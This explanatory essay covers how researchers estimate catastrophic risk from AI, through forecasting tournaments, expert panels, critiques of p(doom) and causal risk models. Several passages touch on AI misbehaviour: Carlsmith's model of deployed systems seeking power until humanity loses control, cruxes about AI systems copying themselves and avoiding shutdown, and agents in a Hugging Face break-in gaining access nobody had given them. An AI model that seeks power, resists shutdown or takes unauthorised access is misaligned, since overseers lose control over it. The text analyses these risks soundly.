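No human record can include humanity's extinction, however dangerous the past was, because nobody would be left to record it. Some researchers conclude that our survival makes estimates of catastrophic risk too low, much as interviewing only the soldiers who survived a war would make it seem safer than it was. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that our survival biases the historical record in this way.

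One reason to agree with him is that long survival is unlikely if the risk is high. With a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would have had only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. Survival is therefore good evidence that long-standing dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes, pose little risk in any given year, but much weaker evidence about a danger that has existed for only a few years.

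Selective memory also distorts the record. Open Philanthropy notes that believers in long-range forecasting usually list a few predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Ehrlich and DiIulio are famous partly because they were so wrong, and few people remember the forecasters whose modest predictions were roughly right. Their cases can therefore show how a premise can fail, but not how often that happens.

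Checking every forecast in a set of documents avoids this problem, but researchers can't score forecasts that are too vague. Mullins had to drop some for using words like "perhaps". A warning that AI "could kill us all" by the end of the decade is also too vague to score, because even if this hasn't happened by 2030, people could still argue that the warning was true.

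## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Forecasters can score a warning like Coxon's only after turning it into a question with a definite answer, such as "Will AI have killed every human by 31 December 2030?" Nobody would be alive to record a yes to that question, but forecasters can also ask about smaller disasters, such as an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people, and check the answer either way.

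Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts. It begins with writing the question. Each participant then makes an estimate alone, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. Next, the participants exchange reasons, and some may discover that they had read the question differently or missed evidence. Finally, they revise their estimates and the organisers combine them.

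The method of combining estimates can affect a group's final figure more than the discussion does. Suppose five people put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 3%, 10% and 40%. The median, or middle estimate, is 3%, but the mean is 11.2%. If the most worried person raised their estimate from 40% to 90%, the median would stay the same and the mean would rise to 21.2%.

Surveys, Delphi panels and tournaments each use different parts of this procedure. In a survey, people usually answer once and don't exchange reasons. A survey can reach thousands of people cheaply, but many will have thought about the question for only a few minutes. A Delphi panel answers in several anonymous rounds, and between rounds the organisers show everyone the spread of estimates and the reasons behind them. A tournament adds scores and prizes, which give people a reason to be accurate even when a bolder forecast would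 attract more attention.

### Four months of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to see whether people who disagreed about humanity's future could change one another's minds. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. They earned rewards for accurate predictions and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Predictions about 2100 can't be checked soon enough to award prizes, so the organisers also tested payments for predicting what the other participants would say.

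The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity. The experts in the last row are the AI experts, and those in the other rows come from several fields.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

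Estimates varied widely within each group, which the medians don't show. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Those in the lower quarter were therefore below the median superforecaster.

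According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Several later blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments, often with anonymous teammates. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten most of his own reasoning. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

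About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is in general, and would remain even if everyone agreed about AI.

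Wording may also have affected the numbers. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when researchers asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most of the experts already had carefully thought-out views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the AI experts' median was only about eight times the superforecasters', so even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

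### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The tournament had 172 questions, and the answers to 38 of them are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probability that each gave to what actually happened.

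| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

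The experts' better results on AI are only weak evidence that they are also more likely to be right about extinction. All four results come from the same few years of rapid progress, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Superforecasters were also more accurate on the climate questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about how quickly their own field moves.

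Individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. Predictions of catastrophe require judging when a trend is about to break, and this result weakens the hope that experts can do so.

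The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants gave similar estimates to the least accurate quarter. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

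### What would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a smaller and more intensive exchange, which should have worked better if a lack of real conversation explained the earlier failure to converge. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the participants' estimates do not represent experts or forecasters in general.

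At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. The worried group would be somewhat less worried if AI progressed for years without one. But the researchers calculated that the answer to one of the top questions could be expected to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point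 gap between the groups' estimates by only about 1.2 points.

Other cruxes mattered mostly to one side. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and evidence of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, because agents gained access that nobody had given them. But the agents weren't trying to avoid shutdown, so sceptics could reasonably treat the break-in as only part of the evidence they wanted.

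Despite their different headline numbers, the two sides gave similar answers to some questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. They differed most on timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. A sceptic who expects four more centuries of human control can regard AI as very dangerous and still give a tiny probability of catastrophe by 2100.

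McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to look for better cruxes. The interviews, reported in *Conditional Trees*, produced 75 forecasting questions. Such questions are useful even if nobody converges, because each side says in advance what would count against its view.

### What the expert panel expected in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts every few months. In the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning one that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

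Forecasters answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's estimates.

| AI catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are conditional probabilities, so quoting the 10% without its condition overstates what the experts said. When the panel began in late 2025, according to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave the rapid scenario 23% and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in that middle case is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk by 2100 is roughly 4% to 8%. This estimate is rough because medians from different groups of respondents do not combine exactly. Also, the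 23% and 28% are forecasts of the share of the panel that would choose each scenario in 2030, which isn't quite the same as a probability.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade looks very high compared with these. Even assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert gave 5% for a far less severe disaster by 2050. Hubinger's estimate is not typical of expert opinion, though he may know things that most of the panel does not.

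The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely than extinction. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035, most often through an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

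### Eighteen risks above 10%

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) reported much more alarming numbers at almost the same time in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

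The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if no new safeguards were introduced. Their highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With pragmatic efforts, both estimates fell to about 12%, and the estimate for competition between developers fell from 16.6% to about 7%. All 24 estimates stayed above 5%.

"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable blow to democracy or privacy. LEAP's catastrophe requires over 800 million deaths at today's population. Americans report losing nearly $21 billion a year to cybercrime, and at that rate losses would pass $100 billion in five years without anyone dying. Most of those losses have no known connection to AI, but they show how much easier the financial threshold is to reach. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge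 that the different thresholds may not be equally bad, and that experts may have had different ones in mind.

The panel may have been more worried than experts in general. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 took part, while others nominated themselves. Participants rated only the risks they knew well. This made use of their knowledge, but people often specialise in a danger because it worries them. The study also reports means, so a few very high estimates could raise the result considerably.

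The table shows why nobody should read these numbers as rival answers to one question.

| Who gave the estimate | What happens | By | Assuming | Combined by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Nothing further | Median | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Nothing further | Median | 3% |
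| LEAP experts | An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | Slow progress | Median | 2% |
| LEAP experts | An AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | 2100 | Rapid progress | Median | 10% |
| Delphi experts | Dangerous capabilities lead to a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | 2030 | No new safeguards | Mean | 21.5% |

The Delphi estimates can't be added up either, because eighteen risks at 10% each would come to 180%. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, and 10% if all eighteen described the same disaster. The true relationship lies somewhere between, because an AI-designed weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition could make either more likely. The study did not ask for a combined probability, and the researchers warned against calculating one, according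 to GlobeNewswire (2026).

Another problem is that every estimate includes a guess about how people will respond. An astronomer can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody deflects it. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because making a system do what its owner wants is part of making a good product. The Delphi study's two scenarios were meant to separate the danger from the response, but the researchers described the second in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined strict laws and another a few more tests.

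### Why a good track record settles so little

Researchers usually compare forecasters by scoring their predictions. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and a lower average is better.

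If the century ended without extinction, the superforecasters' 0.38% would score 0.0038², or about 0.00001, and the AI experts' 3% would score 0.0009, a difference of less than 0.001. On an ordinary question that turns out yes, such as whether a candidate will win an election, saying 71% instead of 70% improves the score by 0.0059, more than six times as much. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate the risk of extinction eightfold and make up for it with a slightly better forecast on an ordinary question.

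Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of every event, and a second who does too but never says less than 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. The second forecaster's average Brier score is worse by ∫₀^0.01 (0.01 − p)² dp, or about 0.0000003. Chance makes individual scores vary by roughly a million times that much. Since averaging n scores reduces this noise by a factor of √n, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably which forecaster was better.

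They conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare events, but that depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events, and each really has a one-in-a-million chance. If the forecaster were right, we would expect five of them to happen, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Seeing none would therefore reveal the overestimate. Researchers can test calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen, by asking about many rare events. They still can't test whether someone who is well calibrated on floods and bank failures is also well calibrated on superintelligence.

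### The case against p(doom)

Many people in AI now state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Some mean only extinction, while others include a permanent loss of control, and they often give no date. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore these numbers, because there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic and none of them works for existential risk from AI.

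Estimating the risk from AI inductively, by counting similar past cases, fails because there is no suitable reference class. Estimating it deductively means calculating the probability from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves subjective judgement, which critics call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the probabilities given by an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by at least a factor of 100.

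Their objection is partly political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and an expert's guess of 10% doesn't provide one. They also give several reasons the guesses may be too high. People often enter AI research because they believe it will change the world, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Some scoring rules impose an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to report the upper end of their range.

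When AI as Normal Technology reissued the essay in October 2026, a new preface clarified that the essay does not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead. The preface supports forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. The essay's objection is that people hear "10%" and assume that a tested method produced it, as with probabilities of rain or car accidents.

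Véliz argues more broadly. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses and often wishful, and that panic about them can increase risk by making people willing to give power to whoever promises safety. She writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", and compares one group's 30.5% estimate for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 with another study's 2.1% for one that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Some of that gap comes from the questions, because the first estimate covers an extra century. She also thinks the lower estimates are probably closer to the truth, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that we are clueless.

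The economist Tim Harford worries that exchanging probabilities replaces more useful thinking. He retells a story about a mainframe computer maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not ask whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would not have saved them. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of an AI disaster at 10% has not said how it would happen, which anyone trying to prevent it needs to know.

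That is a good reason to ask forecasters for more than a number, and the better exercises do. LEAP collects written reasons and separates the scenarios. The 2023 collaboration identified what each side would treat as evidence. Harford's objection applies much more to a percentage in a social media post than to these exercises.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument has a gap, because a government that rejects the numbers still has to judge the risk. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) observes that every decision involves an implicit forecast. A government that lets companies release ever more capable models is acting as if the risk is tolerable, and it can't justify that from past cases or theory either. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This principle is reasonable for ordinary regulation, but less obviously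 right when the people exposed to the danger never agreed to it. One reader also asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so uncertain about the risk yet confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

The point about forecasters reporting the upper end of their range is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 2% or practically zero. The right probability for making a decision is the average, 1%, so a forecaster who honestly reports 1% is not exaggerating.

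They also say that if we trust any of the tournament's numbers, we should trust the superforecasters' over the experts', because research has found forecasting specialists more accurate than subject experts. The scores on the 38 questions do not support this, since the two groups were about equally accurate and the experts did better on AI.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, offers a more modest defence. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he compares the work to surveys that have asked economists about inflation and growth since the 1960s. A single survey may be wrong, but repeating the same question shows how beliefs change and which events change them. This defence holds up against most of the criticism, because estimates that are consistently too high can still show whether beliefs are changing. But the comparison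 requires asking similar people the same question each time, so differences between the 2022 tournament and the Delphi study don't establish a trend.

Choosing better forecasters won't settle the matter either. A comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, so this figure doesn't directly contradict the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. But the large difference suggests that skilled forecasters disagree with each other almost as much as with the experts.

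### Forecasts by AI systems

Since 2025, AI systems have become serious forecasters. Most combine a leading language model with software that guides it through research, splits the work among several copies and combines their conclusions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one such system how likely it was that the rate of common colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system consulted 212 sources and answered 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A competing system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%.

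The systems have also done well on questions with known answers, which matters because agreement alone does not show that any of them is right. Telling the Future, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, reports the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its benchmark. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that in early September two AI models took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines. Luck matters in a single competition of about fifty questions, but AI systems also did well on the benchmark.

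Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, is now involved in applying such systems to AI risk. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook uses them to estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters of different sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of 10% of the world's population. According to Harford, their estimates for the largest disaster are under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, and their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 is 8.5%. The forecasts of smaller disasters are the most promising part of the project, because some of them can probably be checked soon enough to show how accurate the systems are.

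The larger ones require kinds of forecasting that nobody has yet shown AI systems can do well. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on conversations with researchers at the institute, lists four. The first is conditional forecasting, which asks what will happen if something else does. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at this than at ordinary questions. The second is causal forecasting, which asks what effect one thing has on another. Countries that regulate AI strictly might have more accidents because accidents led them to regulate, so a correct conditional forecast could still mislead a government about the effects of regulation. To test causal forecasting, researchers are using a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and compare the results.

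The third is progress in AI, which both human and machine forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among their failures. Some experts attribute the repeated misses to a single run of bad luck, since the forecasting questions are closely related. Others suspect that starting from past rates and adjusting slightly, which works almost everywhere else, works badly for AI. Telling a machine forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because it raises all its AI estimates without working out what faster progress would lead to.

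The last is long-range forecasting. The systems are too new to have a track record over decades, and they are hard to test on past events because their training data already covers them. An estimate of the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 depends on both long-range forecasting and a forecast of AI progress.

The machine estimates are also less independent than they seem. Under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050 are close to the LEAP experts' estimates, which a system that searches the web can read. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2024 that published medians would anchor later human forecasters, and the same could happen to machines. If an AI system and an expert panel both estimate 5%, the system may only be repeating the panel's estimate.

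## Building a risk estimate from a chain of causes

A risk model replaces a single figure, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe, with a chain of steps, each with its own estimate, so a critic can see which estimate to dispute. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into laying out a path of causes from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely that path is and how much harm it would do. The paper treats an AI system's score on a test of dangerous abilities as an input to the model, not as a measure of risk, because the harm also depends on who uses those abilities and against whom.

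### Fault trees and event trees

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts from the disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and traces what could follow, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail.

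Suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing in an emergency, and the core overheats only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of overheating is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose both pumps depend on the same power supply, which has a 0.1% chance of failing. The core overheats if the supply fails or if both pumps fail, so the chance rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

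Shared causes of this kind are a real danger. In March 1975, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to insulation. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled safety systems that engineers had expected to back one another up.

The Reactor Safety Study was a better guide to which dangers mattered most than to how likely they were. In 1978, a review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. But the study had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that worried regulators most. In 1979, a stuck valve and confused operators led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

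### Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation

When people carry out an attack, their skill can be a shared cause, like the power supply. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average chance of success at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages for two steps gives 25%. The correct chance of completing both steps is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1², or 41%, because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably skilled.

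A Bayesian network can represent this in a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, here from skill to both steps. Each effect has a separate probability for every combination of its causes. Modellers can also use the network to update their estimates from evidence. If they see an attacker complete the first step, they should raise the probability that he is skilled from 50% to 90%.

Analysts are seldom sure of the numbers they put in. Suppose there could be either 100 or 1,000 attacks a year, the success rate could be either 1% or 10%, and each success costs $1 million. If all four combinations are equally likely, there is a 25% chance that the expected annual loss is $1 million, a 50% chance that it is $10 million, and a 25% chance that it is $100 million. A real model has too many combinations to list, so analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random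 value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

The average in this example is about $30 million, although three quarters of the runs would give $10 million or less. A planner who looked only at the most common result would miss most of the expected loss. Running the simulation a million times would not make the inputs more accurate, because the computer draws only from the ranges people give it.

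### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known model of this kind for AI takeover can be calculated by hand. In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the prediction into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six steps happen by 2070. The table shows his estimates and the effect of moving each one by ten percentage points, with the last capped at 100%.

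| Step | Ten points lower | Carlsmith's figure | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 30% | 40% | 50% |
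| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **All six** | **1.6%** | **5%** | **13%** |

Few people can confidently say whether the right figure for a step is 40% or 50%, yet differences of that size across several steps change the total by a factor of eight. The same ten-point change has a larger effect on steps with low figures. Raising 40% to 50% increases the total by a quarter, while raising 80% to 90% increases it by an eighth.

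In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Adding about seven percentage points to each step would have been enough to reach 10%, so someone can double an estimate like this by changing their mind only slightly about each step. His original figures are now mainly of historical interest because he chose them before ChatGPT existed. The structure is still useful because it shows which steps depend on evidence about people. The second step depends on what companies and governments want, the fourth on whether they deploy systems they have reason to distrust, and the fifth on whether they stop the damage in time.

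### Too many steps, or too good a story

Dividing a prediction into steps can make it seem less likely than it is. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this way of reaching a low number the multiple-stage fallacy.

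One possible mistake is to treat the steps as independent. An attacker who completes the early steps is more likely to be skilled, and so more likely to complete the later ones. For the skilled and unskilled attackers described above, multiplying the average success rates for six steps gives 1.6%, but the true chance of completing all six is 27%.

Carlsmith avoided this in principle by making each figure conditional on the earlier steps, but such figures are hard to estimate. For the fifth step, we have to imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. In that world, control has evidently proved difficult, which should raise the estimate, but governments have also had an unmistakable warning, which should lower it. Someone who pictures today's world instead will miss both effects.

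A chain of steps also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's estimate, for example, leaves out the risk that someone uses AI to make a pathogen. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 14%.

People are bad at noticing when possible causes are missing. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. With the full tree, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several main branches, that share should have risen to about 47%, but rose only to 14%. Experienced mechanics also overlooked much of what was missing.

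A detailed story can produce the opposite error and make a prediction look too likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in the following year. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group gave an average chance of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. A break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason, but the invasion made the break easier to imagine.

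Both errors let a modeller reach almost any conclusion. Ten necessary steps with an 80% chance each give a total probability of 11%, while ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give 40%. A sceptic can lower the total by adding steps, and an alarmist can raise it by adding routes, while every individual number still looks reasonable.

### From a hacking test to an annual loss

The non-profit SaferAI has developed a more systematic approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

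The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. The categories suggested in the methodology would allow 560 combinations, so the researchers kept nine that were realistic, had often happened before, and seemed likely to become more dangerous with AI. These range from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying by the most capable states.

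For each scenario, the expected loss in a year is the number of attackers × the attempts each makes × the chance that an attempt succeeds × the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split an attempt into stages that the attacker must all complete, such as getting into a network and taking control of it. The experts estimate the chance of completing each stage, assuming the previous one succeeded.

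The next step is to estimate the baseline risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. The researchers took figures from crime statistics, security companies and past cases, and asked a specialist to review each model. They tested one reviewer by secretly altering three of the 12 probabilities in a model, changing 50% to 85%, 70% to 90% and 90% to 25%. He objected to all three changed figures. This is mildly reassuring, but he knew that some figures might be false, and he called the one raised from 70% to 90% only "a little high". In their notes on the three original figures, the researchers warn that the source material is weak.

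To connect the baseline to AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tests as indicators of AI capability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They then asked experts to suppose that a particular task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker with access to that system would be to complete this stage. The uplift is the difference between that estimate and the baseline.

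The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round panel. The panel covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, but each expert had to estimate ten inputs at five levels of AI capability and give a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary specialists.

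Finally, they turned every estimate into a probability distribution and combined the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, they used a distribution with the mean (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, b the highest and m the most likely. If the most likely number of attackers is 30 and the limits are 10 and 200, the mean is 55. A higher upper limit therefore raises the estimated risk even if the most likely value stays the same. Each run of the simulation used only one expert's answers, so that one person's optimism about attackers was not combined with another's pessimism about defences.

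The leading AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase for fraudulent emails sent by amateurs. An AI system that could solve all the tests would increase losses much more. The proportion of scenarios with higher losses is a poor guide to cybercrime as a whole, because the researchers picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help.

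The estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, ransom attacks on large companies and spying by states. The imaginary specialists thought unreliable AI tools might hinder such capable attackers. But part of the fall came from the method, because the specialists often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

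### How much depends on what people do

The number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes depend almost entirely on human behaviour, including how many people want to commit the crime, whether they expect to profit, and how persistent they are. Damage also depends partly on behaviour, since in a ransom attack it depends on whether the victim pays. The chance of success is the most technical of the four factors, though it too depends on how careful the defenders are.

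These behavioural inputs have some of the weakest evidence. Criminals don't publish their numbers or how often they fail, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. The human experts disagreed much more about the uplift to quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the uplift to probabilities. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because estimates of the number of attackers have no upper limit like the 100% limit on probabilities.

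To see how much each input contributed to the uncertainty, Murray and colleagues calculated how much the range of possible losses would change if they knew that input's true value. All four inputs mattered to a similar degree, and learning any one of them would still leave the total very uncertain. These measures don't add up to 100%, so we can't say that the two counts account for half the uncertainty.

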